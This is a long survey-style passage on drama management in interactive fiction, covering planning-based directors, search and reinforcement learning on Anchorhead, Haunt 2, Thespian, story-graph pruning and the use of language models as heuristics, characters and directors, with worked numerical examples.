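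The planner's guarantee depends on an accurate world state. Suppose the player burns down the guardhouse and, in the game, the letter burns with it. If the author's operation for arson lists only the building as destroyed, the planner will still send the sergeant to collect the letter.

The manager also has to detect every threat to the plot. The Mediator receives the player's commands before they take effect. The Automated Story Director depends on monitoring programs called daemons, each of which checks for one fact, such as the death of the Wolf, and reports it afterwards. If a daemon is missing, the director can keep following a plan that has already failed.

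Harris acknowledges that some exceptions have no suitable failure mode or alternative plan, so the system can only let the story break or tell the player that the action is impossible. The Automated Story Director avoids this problem by giving up parts of the planned story. Some players of Little Red Riding Hood made a game of saving Red and her grandmother from being eaten, and kept doing it until the director abandoned those islands. They probably had more fun that way, but an author who had counted on the islands would have lost them.

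### Using a language model to search for repairs

Even when a repair exists, the planner may not find it. If ten actions are possible at each step, there are a million sequences of six actions. Planners therefore use a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how many actions remain before the goal, to explore the most promising sequences first. Some newer managers instead sample continuations at random, a method called Monte Carlo search.

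Language models are trained on many stories, so they might be good at guessing how one could continue. Senanayake and Ware (2025), in *Language Models as Narrative Planning Heuristics*, tested this on eleven benchmark problems. They first ran exhaustive searches, some lasting up to three days, to find story states with a known exact distance from a goal. For up to 1,000 states per problem, they described the situation to GPT-4o mini, asked it for the shortest completion of the story, and counted the actions in its answer. They compared these counts with the estimates of three standard heuristics, which simplify the problem by treating a fact as permanent once it becomes true.

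GPT-4o mini beat all three standard heuristics on only one of the eleven problems, even after Senanayake and Ware rescaled each method to its own best advantage. They also checked whether the first action in the model's answer was one known to lead to a solution. In a science-fiction problem, it was 53 per cent of the time with the model's best prompt, against 34 per cent for the standard method. In a hospital problem, the figures were 9 and 50 per cent. In a story about lovers exchanging gifts, the model made mistakes about who was in which room and had characters hand presents to people who weren't there. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

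This experiment tested the estimates without using them to run a search. In *Planning Stories Neurally*, Farrell and Ware did use a language model to guide a planner's search. The model suggested which events to explore first, and they found that this helped in most of their test stories. This is safe because the planner still checks every precondition, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot put an impossible event into the plot.

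Giving the model a veto is riskier. In *Narrative Planning Using LLMs as a Model of Action Believability*, Senanayake, Ware and Birchmeier built Halberd, a planner that asks a language model which possible actions make sense for the characters and discards the rest. This addresses the problem of the helpful sergeant. They compared it with Sabre, an older planner that handles motives by running a separate search for every character involved in every action. Sabre examined about 7.4 million story states in three hours and produced 25 stories. The fastest version of Halberd examined only about 4,300 states, but took nearly five hours because each call to the model was slow, and found 20 stories. When readers chose between pairs of stories, they picked Sabre's 90 times and Halberd's 89 times.

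All four versions of Halberd failed on the more demanding goals of a fantasy story that Sabre could solve. Senanayake and colleagues suggest that the language model may have thrown out an action the solution needed. In a drama manager, that mistake would make a repairable plot seem impossible to fix.

### A promise the planner never hears

Riedl and colleagues deliberately left conversation out of the plot. Their director requires the Wolf to eat Red but leaves the famous exchange about the Wolf's appearance to the characters. The researchers saw this as an advantage because players can say and do a great deal without threatening such an abstract plot. It was also fairly safe because the characters chose from dialogue that people had written to fit the story.

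If a language model plays the guard, the player can ask him to keep the letter overnight and bring it to the bridge at dawn, and he can promise to do it. Talking to the guard has no effects in the manager's model, so the conversation counts as consistent. That evening the manager instructs him to hand over the letter at the gate, as planned. If the player is there, the guard breaks his promise for no reason. If the player has gone to wait at the bridge, the handover can't take place, and the manager has no record of the promise that explains why.

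A character's lie can stop the story, as Marta's tale about the river could. If the guard falsely says he has already shown the letter to the mayor, the player may leave on other business. But every causal link still holds, so the planner finds nothing to repair.

A character can cause trouble even by telling the truth. The guard might tell the player what the letter says. The player then runs to the mayor, also played by a language model, who thanks him and promises to bar the gates. But the game state doesn't record that the mayor has been warned, so the attack goes ahead unchanged.

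An author can bring speech into the plan by treating it as an operation with effects. If the game records (guard, promised, bridge at dawn), the planner can move the handover to the bridge. The author must then decide in advance which kinds of statement matter, and the game can misread statements in the same ways as *Façade*. The Automated Story Director can already use daemons to check what its characters believe, because their programs store those beliefs as data. It has no such record of what the player believes, even though the player has to take the letter to the mayor.

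## Anchorhead: searching for the manager's best move

The Automated Story Director could plant bomb after bomb because its planner checked only whether a story could reach the states the author had asked for. Search-based drama management instead compares possible stories by quality. The author writes a formula that scores any complete story, and after each plot point the manager looks for the move with the best expected score. Bates proposed the approach, and Peter Weyhrauch developed it in his 1997 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon.

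Much of the later research uses *Anchorhead*, a text adventure by Michael S. Gentry in the style of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. The player's character has just moved to a strange town where her husband has inherited a mansion. In *Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead*, Nelson and Mateas (2005) turned the second of the game's seven days into a self-contained story with two subplots, either of which can end it. In one, the player finds a safe behind a loose book. The safe contains a puzzle box with a lens inside, and when she fits the lens to a telescope she sees an evil god approaching Earth on a comet. In the other, she gives a vagrant liquor to get him talking and learns about William, a deformed child who supposedly died soon after birth but whose coffin contains the skeleton of an animal.

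### Plot points, moves and scores

The game sends the manager plot points rather than the player's individual commands. To find the safe, the player has to enter the right room, search the bookshelf and pick up the right book, but the manager receives only "found safe". Ordering constraints record what is physically possible. For example, the player can open the safe only after finding both the safe and its combination. Some constraints can be met in more than one way. The vagrant can discuss William after any of three earlier plot points in which the player hears of William.

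The manager's moves act on plot points:

| Move | Example from *Anchorhead* |
|---|---|
| Cause a plot point | The vagrant starts talking about his past without being asked |
| Hint at one | He mentions that the key to the crypt is in the basement |
| Deny one permanently | The bookcase that would have hidden the safe becomes an ordinary bookcase |
| Deny one temporarily | The shopkeeper won't part with an amulet for now |
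| Re-enable one | The shopkeeper becomes willing to hand it over |
| End the game | The story stops after the player has seen the god |

Many moves make sense only at certain moments. The vagrant can't bring up his past while the player is across town, so Nelson and Mateas allowed some moves only after a plot point that happens in the right place. They also warn against permanent denials. Removing the safe might give the best result nine times out of ten, but the manager can't put it back if a player turns out to need it.

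The author's scoring formula, or *evaluation function*, is a weighted sum of features that each range from 0 to 1. Nelson and Mateas used seven. Three reward stories in which successive events happen in the same place, concern the same subject, or follow from something that gave the player a reason to pursue them. Two more reward stories that mix the subplots early and then settle on one. The last two measure the manager's interference. "Choices" measures how many plot points could have come next at each step, and "manipulativity" uses the author's estimate of how suspicious each move would look.

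The formula therefore scores the experience of playing rather than the quality of the plot on paper. A novel can change location in every chapter without harm, but Weyhrauch argued that constant changes of location in a game probably mean the player is trudging between events.

### Calculating what a hint is worth

To compare moves, the manager needs a player model, which estimates what the player will do next. Weyhrauch's model treats every available plot point as equally likely unless the manager has hinted at it. As Roberts and Isbell describe it, each plot point has a weight, a hint multiplies the weight of its target, and a plot point's probability is its weight divided by the total. With four available plot points of weight 1, each has a probability of 25 per cent. If a hint multiplies one weight by 6, the total becomes 9 and that plot point's probability rises to 67 per cent.

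Let *h* be the history so far, meaning all the plot points and moves up to now. If the story is complete, its value *V*(*h*) is the author's score. Otherwise

*V*(*h*) = max over *m* of Σ *P*(*e* | *h*, *m*) × *V*(*h*, *m*, *e*)

Here *m* is one of the manager's possible moves, including doing nothing, and *e* is a plot point that could come next. *P* is the probability of *e* after that move, according to the player model. For each move, the manager averages over what the player might do, then picks the move with the highest average. A chess program searches in a similar way but scores each move by the opponent's most damaging reply. The manager uses an average instead because the player of a story isn't normally trying to ruin it.

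As an invented example, suppose the player is investigating the disappearance of a lighthouse keeper. The story works well if she reads his logbook before she finds his wrecked boat, and the author's formula gives it 0.9. In the other order it scores 0.4. According to the player model, she will read the logbook first with probability 0.3 if the manager does nothing. The expected score is then

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

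The manager could have a fisherman mention that the keeper wrote everything down. The model predicts that this hint would raise the probability to 0.8, but the formula subtracts 0.1 because the hint might seem manipulative:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.70

The manager gives the hint. But if this player ignores fishermen, the probability stays at 0.3 and the real expected score is 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. The manager calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that the hint would influence the player, so it made the story worse. With these numbers, the hint is worth giving only if it raises the probability above 0.5.

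The scoring can also be wrong. If the hint is so annoying that its penalty should have been 0.3, its true expected score is 0.50, which is worse than doing nothing, even if the model's 0.8 is correct.

### From Tea for Three to Anchorhead

Weyhrauch tested the method on *Tea for Three*, a simplified version of the detective game *Deadline*. He used symmetries in the story to search every possible continuation, and stored the results in a table of about 2.7 million entries. With this search, the average managed story scored higher than 99 per cent of unmanaged stories.

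He also tried SAS+, a method that needs less computation. It searches only a short way ahead, then generates a sample of random completions and averages their scores. Looking just one step ahead, it reached the 97th percentile, so it seemed that a manager could do almost as well without searching everything.

For the second day of *Anchorhead*, the table for a complete search would have needed at least hundreds of millions of entries, too many to be practical in 2005. Nelson and Mateas therefore tested SAS+ with two seconds per decision. They generated 10,000 unmanaged stories by choosing plot points at random, and ran 100 managed stories with a simulated player. The average managed story reached only the 64th percentile, whether the simulated player ignored hints or followed them as often as the manager expected. The median rose from the 59th percentile to the 63rd when the player followed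 hints.

The manager still improved the stories, but far less than in *Tea for Three*, partly because the random completions contain no further moves by the manager. SAS+ therefore evaluates each move as if it were one of the last, and handles combinations of moves badly. For example, making the shopkeeper withhold the amulet may be useful only if he offers it again at a better moment.

Nelson and Mateas then checked whether they had given the manager poor moves. They let it cause, temporarily deny or re-enable every plot point, including many that the real game could not plausibly have controlled in this way. Even with nearly complete power over the story, the manager produced lower scores than no manager at all, because the extra moves gave SAS+ more ways to make a mistake. A thorough search could not have scored lower than no manager, because it could always choose to do nothing.

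### Learning the moves before play

A manager must choose its moves quickly during a game, but its developers can run computations for days beforehand. Nelson, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Declarative Optimization-Based Drama Management*, used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves its choices through repeated trials. Their program ran many thousands of simulated stories. It estimated the value of each unfinished story from its estimate for the next state, and used the author's score for completed stories. A neural network stored the estimates because there were too many possible histories for a table. During play, the manager only had to choose the move that led to the state with the highest estimate.

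Nelson and colleagues got better results by training the manager with a partly hostile simulated player than with the kind of player it would meet later, which would be the usual practice. The partly hostile player sometimes headed for the states the manager rated worst and sometimes for those it rated best. They suggest that an occasionally hostile player forces the manager to avoid situations in which a later choice could easily spoil the story. Training with a player who always cooperated gave the worst results.

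They compared the methods on *Tea for Three* and on one subplot of *Anchorhead*. These are the percentiles reached by the average managed story:

| Method | *Tea for Three* | *Anchorhead* subplot |
|---|---|---|
| SAS+ | 96 | 43 |
| Learning with an ordinary simulated player | 81 | 80 |
| Learning with a sometimes hostile player | 91 | 83 |

SAS+ did best on the simple story, but on the *Anchorhead* subplot its average story scored below the median story without a manager. The unmanaged stories fell into three clusters of low, middling and high quality. Nelson and colleagues think a few early decisions determine which cluster a story ends up in. SAS+ missed those decisions, while ordinary learning avoided nearly all the low-quality stories.

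With both subplots restored, no method did particularly well. Learning produced consistently high scores once the manager had power over every plot point, which suggests that the realistic moves had been too weak. But the resulting stories were nearly all identical, because the manager had found a few sequences that scored well and forced every player through them.

### Aiming for a range of stories

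The sameness comes from always choosing the best move. In *Targeting Specific Distributions of Trajectories in MDPs*, Roberts, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed replacing the goal of the highest score with a target for how often each trajectory should occur. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of events, and an MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. The game's author sets the target frequencies, and the manager chooses its moves at random, with probabilities calculated to produce those frequencies.

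In the lighthouse story, the author might want 60 per cent of players to read the logbook first. If the manager gives the hint with probability *q*, the player model predicts

0.8*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.6

so *q* is 0.6. If the author wanted 90 per cent, there would be no solution, because even a manager that always gave the hint would reach only 80. For a larger story, the program builds a tree of possible trajectories and solves a set of equations like this one at each branching point. Where a solution would require a negative probability, it substitutes zero and rescales the others. Bhat, Roberts and colleagues (2007), in *A globally optimal algorithm for TTD-MDPs*, later found a method that provably gets as close as possible to the author's target, according to a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

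Roberts and colleagues tested their method on a version of *Anchorhead* with 29 plot points and 90 moves. The target excluded every story that scored below 0.55 and slightly favoured the better ones among the rest. The full tree was too large to build, so they built one from a sample of stories, and the simulated player often did something that wasn't in it. When the manager then did nothing further, low-scoring stories became more common. When it switched to SAS+, almost no story scored below 0.55, and the scores above that were well spread. SAS+ alone had produced more very poor stories as well as more good ones. The tree seems to have guided the opening, leaving few enough continuations for SAS+ to handle.

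This gives players more variety but not necessarily more freedom. In *Another Look at Search-Based Drama Management* (2008), Nelson and Mateas pointed out that a manager can choose a story at random and then force the player through it. They counted the manager's moves in the version where it had power over every plot point. In a story of 16 plot points, the manager that aimed at a distribution and the one that maximised the score each made about 15 moves, so the player had almost no influence on the plot with either.

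Their remedy was to raise the weight of "choices" from 15 to 50 per cent of the total score, which reduced both managers to about five moves per story. Weyhrauch had protected the player's freedom differently. He identified twelve goals that a player of *Tea for Three* might have, such as asking a character about a new will, and rewarded stories that kept many of them open early on. His measure is probably closer to what players mean by a choice, but it requires someone to list the goals.

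Random moves can also make it harder for players to see the effects of their actions. A player who replays a story with a different approach can't tell whether the new outcome came from that approach or from the manager's random choices. Nelson and Mateas do see a use for targeted distributions when the goal comes from outside the story, as in a museum that wants to spread visitors across its rooms or a training course that has to cover a certain mix of situations.

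They also revisited the earlier comparison with search. Given a minute between plot points, a more thorough search matched the targeted-distribution method almost exactly, even though that method used a tree of 1.5 million trajectories. Search therefore failed in 2005 partly because of the two-second limit, and that result doesn't show that search can't manage a story of this size.

### Does the author gain anything?

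Even a manager that works well may not be worth the effort if the author could have written a few ordinary rules instead. *Evaluating the Authorial Leverage of Drama Management* (Chen, Nelson and Mateas, 2009) defines *authorial leverage* as the power a tool gives an author to create a good interactive experience, relative to the complexity of using the tool.

They estimated it by working out how many hand-written rules it would take to imitate a manager. Their test game was *EMPath*, a *Zelda*-style adventure with 25 rooms, at most 10 plot points and 32 possible moves. They recorded about 22,000 decisions from 2,500 simulated stories, and a program summarised them as a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a move. A tree with 17 nodes, small enough to write by hand, did only slightly better than no manager. The tree that best matched the manager's performance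 had 70 nodes and included questions such as whether the player had already received the flute.

The difference grew as the game got larger. To expand *EMPath* from 10 plot points to 18, the author had to describe the new plot points and 29 new moves, each in a few lines. The description of a move in which a character hands the player a sword, for example, gives the plot point the move causes and a manipulation rating of 0.9 out of 1. The equivalent decision tree grew so much that Chen and colleagues estimate an author would have had to make hundreds of edits to it. The manager's approach still allowed plenty of variety, since the tree that best imitated it produced more than 6,000 different stories in 50,000 simulated playthroughs.

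The comparison somewhat favors the manager. Nobody writing rules by hand would try to reproduce every decision it makes, and a good designer might get equally enjoyable stories from a handful of different rules. Chen and colleagues also didn't measure how long it takes to devise a scoring formula, which is a substantial job if the first version takes away the player's choices. On the other hand, the decision trees sometimes called for events that had already happened, or denied an essential plot point and never re-enabled it, so correct hand-written rules would have to be even more complicated. The study provides good evidence that managers save work as a story grows, but it doesn't establish how much.

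### Good results on average

If the manager searches every continuation, it gets the highest average score its moves allow, provided that players behave as the model predicts and the formula captures what the author wants. It also can't do worse on average than having no manager. SAS+ doesn't guarantee even that, as the test with nearly unlimited moves showed. Roberts and Isbell say that reinforcement learning has a sound mathematical basis, but that the learned choices will probably not be optimal.

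All the *Anchorhead* results above come from simulated players. The player model doesn't account for where the player is standing, although she is much more likely to discover something in the next room than something across town. It may also predict that a player who has just found a key will unlock the door, even if the door is in a dark corner and she hasn't noticed it. Because the manager acts only after a plot point, a player who wanders for an hour without finding anything gets no help. Nelson and Mateas suggest treating a long lull as a plot point.

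All these managers also apply one model to everyone, whereas a model of the individual player could record that a particular player ignores fishermen. *Drama Management and Player Modeling for Interactive Fiction Games*, by Sharma, Ontañón and colleagues, describes another manager for *Anchorhead* that uses feedback from players to personalise the story. Riedl and colleagues cite a study in which people reported more fun when the game was adapted to a model of the individual player.

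Even if the model is perfectly accurate, a move with a high average score can lead to a bad playthrough. Suppose a move raises the expected score from 0.60 to 0.65, but once in a thousand playthroughs it leads to a scene that the author considers unacceptable and scores as 0. That scene lowers the average by less than 0.001, so the manager still makes the move. An author who wants to rule the scene out has to make it impossible in the game instead of giving it a low score.

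Expected values are better suited to characters who don't always do what the manager asks. If a language model plays the fisherman, he may fail to pass on the hint. Suppose he passes it on only 60 per cent of the time, and the penalty for manipulation applies only when he does. The expected score is then 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.64, which is still better than doing nothing. A developer would have to measure that 60 per cent in tests, and it could change depending on what the player has said to the fisherman. The manager also wouldn't detect it if the fisherman revealed what happened to the keeper, unless the game recorded that as a plot point.

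## Haunt 2, Thespian and story-graph pruning: directing characters with goals of their own

A fisherman who forgets to pass on a hint wastes one of the manager's moves, but characters who act on their own goals can do more damage. Suppose the player has to take a pardon to a prison on the far side of a gorge, and can cross by a rope bridge or by a boat on the river below. The boat belongs to Oda, a smuggler who worries about being followed and may burn it. The player may cut the bridge to escape bandits. If both happen, the pardon never arrives.

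A manager could order Oda to leave the boat alone, change her priorities so that she prefers to keep it, or make it impossible for her to burn it. Researchers have built systems based on each of these methods.

### Giving orders in *Haunt 2*

*AI Characters and Directors for Interactive Computer Games* (Magerko, Laird and colleagues, 2004) describes *Haunt 2*, a ghost story built on the same game engine as Mimesis. Its director belongs to a design called the Interactive Drama Architecture. The player is the ghost of someone murdered at a bed and breakfast, and has to find the murderer and bring them to justice. The ghost can pass through walls and make itself visible, but it can't speak or move objects, so the player has to frighten or entice the living characters into doing things. The ghost can also possess a character who is fairly calm, and sway a decision when the character has no strong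 preference. Each attempt makes the character more anxious, and too many attempts drive the ghost out.

The characters run on Soar, a system for building rule-based AI programs. They have simulated bodies that get cold, tired, hungry and thirsty. A cold character with nothing more urgent to do goes to stand by the parlour fire. The director's orders take priority over such private goals, but the character decides how to carry them out.

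The director can give a character a vague order, such as "be social", or an exact one, such as to go to a particular spot, face a man called Jon and speak line 126 of the dialogue. Both kinds of order work because each character's program arranges its tasks in a hierarchy, from general activities down to single movements, and the director can activate a task at any level. An author can therefore save detailed instructions for moments when the details matter.

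The plot consists of partly ordered plot points, each with preconditions, instructions for the characters and sometimes a time limit. In the first one, the ghost overhears Sally and the Innkeeper talking in the lobby. If the player spends more than two minutes exploring elsewhere, the director can send the pair closer to the ghost before they start talking. Authors can also leave a role open. The director might, for example, choose the living character the player knows least about to find the body.

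A character can follow the director's orders and still spoil a scene. Magerko and colleagues imagine the Innkeeper pouring a drink for one customer when the director tells him to offer one to the player. If he stops pouring and shouts the offer across the room, he has followed the order but looks ridiculous. He should finish pouring and then find a natural moment to make the offer. Getting characters to combine orders with their own activities in this way was the main problem the team was still working on.

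### Predicting the player

The director in *Haunt 2* tries to act before the player does something that threatens the plot, whereas the Mediator in Mimesis waits until the player does it. The director keeps a record of what the player has probably learned, based on what the ghost has seen and heard. It periodically simulates the game with an artificial player that follows simple rules for activities such as exploring and listening. If the artificial player doesn't hold up the story, the director does nothing. If the artificial player violates a precondition or a time limit, the director responds as though the real player had already done so.

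For example, the ghost has to lure someone into the library, where its body is lying. To do this deliberately, the player has to know that the body exists, that the library exists, and that the body is in the library. If one of these facts is missing from the director's record, the artificial player will probably wander until time runs out. The director could then have two characters mention the library while the ghost is listening, well before the real player gets stuck.

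The quality of this help depends on how closely the artificial player matches the real one. If the artificial player fails to enter the library when the real player was about to, the director interferes for no reason. If the artificial player gets there too easily, the director gives no early help and has to wait for the real player to get stuck. The simulation predicts only whether the player is likely to move the story along. In 2004 it did not check whether an ending was still possible, so Magerko and colleagues suggested adding a second search to do that.

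They had shown that the director and the characters could work together, but only in a story one scene long. For a fuller evaluation, they proposed counting how often players overran time limits or threatened later plot points, with and without prediction. Roberts and Isbell later noted that the architecture had a small evaluation of the director's influence, but that nobody had proved anything about it. They considered its invisibility its best quality and thought it might make players feel freer, but nobody had measured this. They also doubted that people without technical training could easily write the player model. *Haunt 2* shows that early direction is feasible, but there is little evidence about how well it works.

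### Changing what a character wants in Thespian

*Thespian*, by Si, Marsella and Pynadath, introduced a system of the same name in which each character has beliefs about the world and the other characters, and several goals, each with a weight. To choose an action, the character estimates how much each possible action would help or harm each goal, multiplies those effects by the weights, and picks the action with the highest total.

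Authors write example stories instead of guessing the weights. A procedure called fitting then searches for weights that would make each character behave as it does in the examples. For instance, if a character gives up money to help a friend, the weight on friendship must be high enough to make that the better choice.

*Directorial Control in a Decision-Theoretic Framework for Interactive Narrative* (Si, Marsella and Pynadath, 2009) added a director to Thespian. Thespian models the player, like the characters, as having goals, so the director can simulate how the story will probably continue. If the simulated story conflicts with the author's aims, the director looks for a change in a character's goals or beliefs that would fix the problem, and the change must be consistent with everything the character has already done.

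Here is an invented example with Oda. She has two goals, safety and money. The weight on safety is *w*, and the weight on money is 1 − *w*. Earlier in the story, the player offered her a bribe to reveal where her camp was, and she refused. Now she is thinking about burning the boat. The effects are as follows, and doing nothing scores 0 for both goals:

| Action | Effect on safety | Effect on money |
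|---|---|---|
| Take the bribe and reveal the camp | −6 | +4 |
| Burn the boat | +4 | −6 |

At the moment *w* is 0.7, so burning the boat scores

0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0

This is better than doing nothing, so Oda will burn it. To prevent this, the director needs a weight for which

4*w* − 6(1 − *w*) < 0

which means that *w* must be below 0.6. But Oda also refused the bribe, and her refusal makes sense only if

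−6*w* + 4(1 − *w*) < 0

so *w* must be above 0.4. The director can choose any value between 0.4 and 0.6. With *w* = 0.5, burning the boat and taking the bribe both score −1. Oda keeps the boat, and someone with her new priorities would still have refused the bribe.

Suppose the player has also seen Oda throw a valuable cargo overboard to escape a patrol, which gained her 3 in safety and cost her 6 in money. That choice makes sense only if *w* is above 0.67, so no weight both explains it and saves the boat. The director can change her beliefs instead. Suppose she gains 4 in safety from burning the boat because she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the player will use it to follow her. If the director lowers her estimate to 20 per cent, and the gain shrinks in proportion, the gain becomes 1.6. With *w* back at 0.7, burning the boat scores about −0.7, and she leaves it alone. The lower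 estimate is reasonable if she knows nothing about the player's plans, but she will look foolish if the player has already chased her down the river. The director then has to find another way to save the story or let her burn the boat.

In 2010 the same researchers evaluated the method by measuring how often it achieved the effects an author had asked for. Consistent motives had priority over the author's wishes, so the director could not force a result by making a character act without a reason. The success rate doesn't establish whether players find the adjusted characters convincing, because players may judge a character on more than the actions in the model. If Oda has spent ten minutes talking about how much she hates being followed, a player may notice the change even though every inequality holds.

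### Removing Oda's options

*Multi-Agent Narrative Experience Management as Story Graph Pruning* (Ware, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) starts from a *story graph*, a map of every state the story can reach and every action that leads from one state to another. The manager then deletes, or prunes, actions by the non-player characters. It never deletes an action that needs only the player's consent, but it can delete one that also needs a character's, so a merchant may refuse to sell something to the player.

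The story of the pardon has five states:

| State | What the player can do | What Oda can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bridge and boat both usable (start) | Cross (to 5), cut the bridge (to 3) | Burn the boat (to 2) |
| 2. Only the bridge usable | Cross (to 5), cut the bridge (to 4) | Nothing relevant |
| 3. Only the boat usable | Cross (to 5) | Burn the boat (to 4) |
| 4. Neither usable | Nothing that helps | Nothing that helps |
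| 5. Pardon delivered | The story is over | The story is over |

State 4 is a dead end. Oda could bring the story there from state 3 by burning the boat, so the manager deletes that action. The player could also bring it there from state 2 by cutting the bridge, but the manager may not delete the player's action. It therefore has to keep the story out of state 2 by deleting Oda's action in state 1, even though an ending is still reachable from state 2.

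A manager that looked only one step ahead would have let Oda burn the boat in state 1, because the bridge was still standing. After pruning, only states 1, 3 and 5 are reachable. The player can either cross at once or cut the bridge and then take the boat, and Oda never burns it.

For a larger graph, a program can do the same thing in rounds. It marks every dead end as unsafe, and then every state from which the player alone could move the story into an unsafe state. It deletes all character actions that lead to a marked state. These deletions may turn other states into dead ends, so the program repeats the process until nothing changes. If it marks the opening state, pruning can't guarantee that an ending stays reachable. This would happen if the player could both cut the bridge and sink the boat. The author would then have to add another way across or make one of those actions fail.

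### A coin, a bandit and 388 million states

Ware and colleagues tested pruning on a small adventure game. The player's grandmother is ill and gives the player a gold coin to buy medicine. A merchant at the market sells medicine and a sword, a guard watches for criminals, and a bandit who wants money and medicine waits at his camp. The game has four places and seven kinds of action, including walking, buying, stealing and attacking. It ends when the player brings the medicine home or dies.

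The complete graph was too big to generate, so the researchers included a character's action only if it began a plan of at most three steps that the character believed would achieve one of its goals. They tracked just nine beliefs, such as where the guard thinks the bandit is. Even so, they needed several days on a supercomputer with 1.5 terabytes of memory. They then applied a series of rules:

| What the rule removes | States left |
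|---|---|
| Actions without a believable purpose | 388,318,086 |
| The first steps of unnecessarily long plans | 93,608,267 |
| Actions a character can leave to the player | 58,191,971 |
| Actions that rule out more endings than an alternative does | 52,262,059 |
| Actions for a less important goal | 30,149,245 |
| Loops | 23,159,543 |
| All but one of a character's remaining actions, chosen arbitrarily | 20,365,197 |
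| Actions that make dead ends reachable | 20,365,187 |

Most of these rules make the characters more believable or give the player more to do. Without the third, the merchant might walk to the player's house to sell the medicine, and the player would never have to go out. The fourth makes the bandit rob the player instead of killing them, because death leaves only one ending. If the player buys a sword, the bandit can no longer rob them, so he is allowed to attack. Otherwise he would follow the player forever without acting.

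The last step removed only ten states and twelve actions, but after it a player could reach an ending from every remaining state. The earlier rules had removed about 95 per cent of the actions in the generated graph, and a player could still have reached a dead end. Clerc and colleagues mention the share of a graph that a manager prunes as one way to measure its control, but in this game that share would be a poor measure of safety.

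The guarantee is narrow. The player's death counts as an ending, so a story is finishable if the bandit can still kill the player. The player can also put off every ending indefinitely.

The graph also doesn't record how the story reached its current state, or which plan a character was following. Without the rule about less important goals, the guard could go to the crossroads to attack the bandit, turn back to his post at the market, and keep walking between the two. Storing each character's current plan would make the graph much larger.

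### What the players noticed

Twenty people, mostly computer science students, played both the pruned game and a version in which the characters acted mostly at random. Ware and colleagues had removed the dead ends from the random version too, and made sure that players could always follow the simplest plan, which was to walk to the market, buy the medicine and go home. The experiment therefore compared how the characters behaved, while Ware and colleagues used the graph to prove that the game could always be finished.

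Sixteen players said the characters felt more realistic in the pruned version, and 16 said their own actions affected the story more in that version. Eighteen thought its characters tried harder to achieve their goals. Thirteen thought they were better at reacting only to things they could see, but that majority is too small to rule out chance.

The random version also did surprisingly well. Participants rated their first game before playing the second, and those who started with the random version also tended to agree that its characters were realistic and had goals. Several invented elaborate explanations for the random events and said they enjoyed the plot twists. Players evidently find reasons for what characters do quite readily. This helps any manager that has to make a character act slightly oddly, but it also means that players finding the characters believable is weak evidence that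 the manager is working.

The University of Kentucky's *Story Graphs* page offers both graphs to anyone who wants to test other techniques. In *Intelligent De-Escalation Training via Emotion-Inspired Narrative Planning*, Fisher, Siler and Ware apply pruning to a virtual-reality trainer for police officers. They want a scenario to end badly exactly when the trainee's mistakes make that possible. This link between mistakes and outcomes matters more in training than in an adventure game, because a trainee who fails through bad luck may learn the wrong lesson.

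### How much depends on Oda

An order depends most on the character who receives it. Oda's program has to recognise the order, give it priority over her fear of being followed, and find a way to carry it out. The *Haunt 2* characters do this because their programmers built them to. If Oda's private goals took priority instead, the director could predict the burning of the boat perfectly and still fail to stop it.

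Changing her motives avoids the conflict, since she then does what the author wants for reasons of her own. She doesn't have to accept any direction, but her program must choose actions by the weights that the director adjusts, and at least one adjustment must fit her past. The more the player has seen her do, the fewer adjustments fit, so this method gets weaker as the story goes on.

Pruning gives the strongest guarantee because once the manager removes the option to burn the boat, the game will not carry it out, however often Oda's program selects it. But someone must be able to list every relevant action and calculate where each one leads. If the author forgets that Oda can also sell the boat, that action is missing from the graph and the proof doesn't cover it. The game must therefore refuse any action that isn't in the graph.

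Removing options also can't make a character do something useful. In the story of the pardon, the player can always reach the ending without Oda's help, but the player in the medicine game may need the merchant to sell. Ware and colleagues' manager avoids this problem by controlling the merchant directly. If the merchant chose his own actions and haggled forever, the player could not reach the good ending, even though the graph would still contain a route to it. An author who wants to rely on pruning alone has to provide routes that don't need any character's consent, or let the game complete the sale after a certain time.

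### If a language model played Oda

In *Haunt 2*, "be social" activates a task that already exists in the character's program, whereas a language model would receive the same order as text. To make orders dependable, a developer would have to give the model a list of actions the game supports, check whether it chose the right one, and provide a fallback if it didn't. Exact dialogue is easier because the game can play line 126 without involving the model.

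Changing motives is much harder. The model has no value of *w* that a director could move from 0.7 to 0.5. A developer could rewrite Oda's description to say that she now cares more about money, but could not calculate whether she would then keep the boat or whether she would still refuse the bribe. To find out, the developer would have to run both situations many times with the new description and count her choices. The test would also have to include her earlier conversation, since she may have told the player that she would burn ten boats before she let anyone follow her.

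The alternative is to keep the numbers outside the language model. A program like Thespian could decide that Oda keeps the boat, and the model could write what she says about it. The director could then make the same calculations as before, but the language model would have no part in Oda's decisions.

Pruning requires the least of the model. In each state, the game could give it a list of safe actions and reject anything else. In the medicine game, the list was reduced to one action per character, but a developer could instead delete only the actions that make a dead end reachable and let the model choose freely among the rest, because the calculation would already have accounted for all of them.

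Such a list can't cover speech. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 pieces. Most are nonsense, but nobody could list the rest or work out what each would lead the player to believe. The guarantee still holds for much of what characters say. For example, Oda may persuade the player to cut the bridge, and the boat will still be there, because the graph already allows for anything the player might do. But if she says she has burned the boat, a player who has already cut the bridge may give up, as with Marta's story about the key.

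## IBSEN and Open-Theatre: one language model directing others

A language model can read whatever Oda says about her boat, which suggests using one to direct the characters as well as to play them. In *IBSEN* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the director is a language model that plans each scene in ordinary sentences and instructs the actors, which are language models that each play one character. The system has no planner, scoring formula or story graph. Several later projects have adopted the same division between director and actors.

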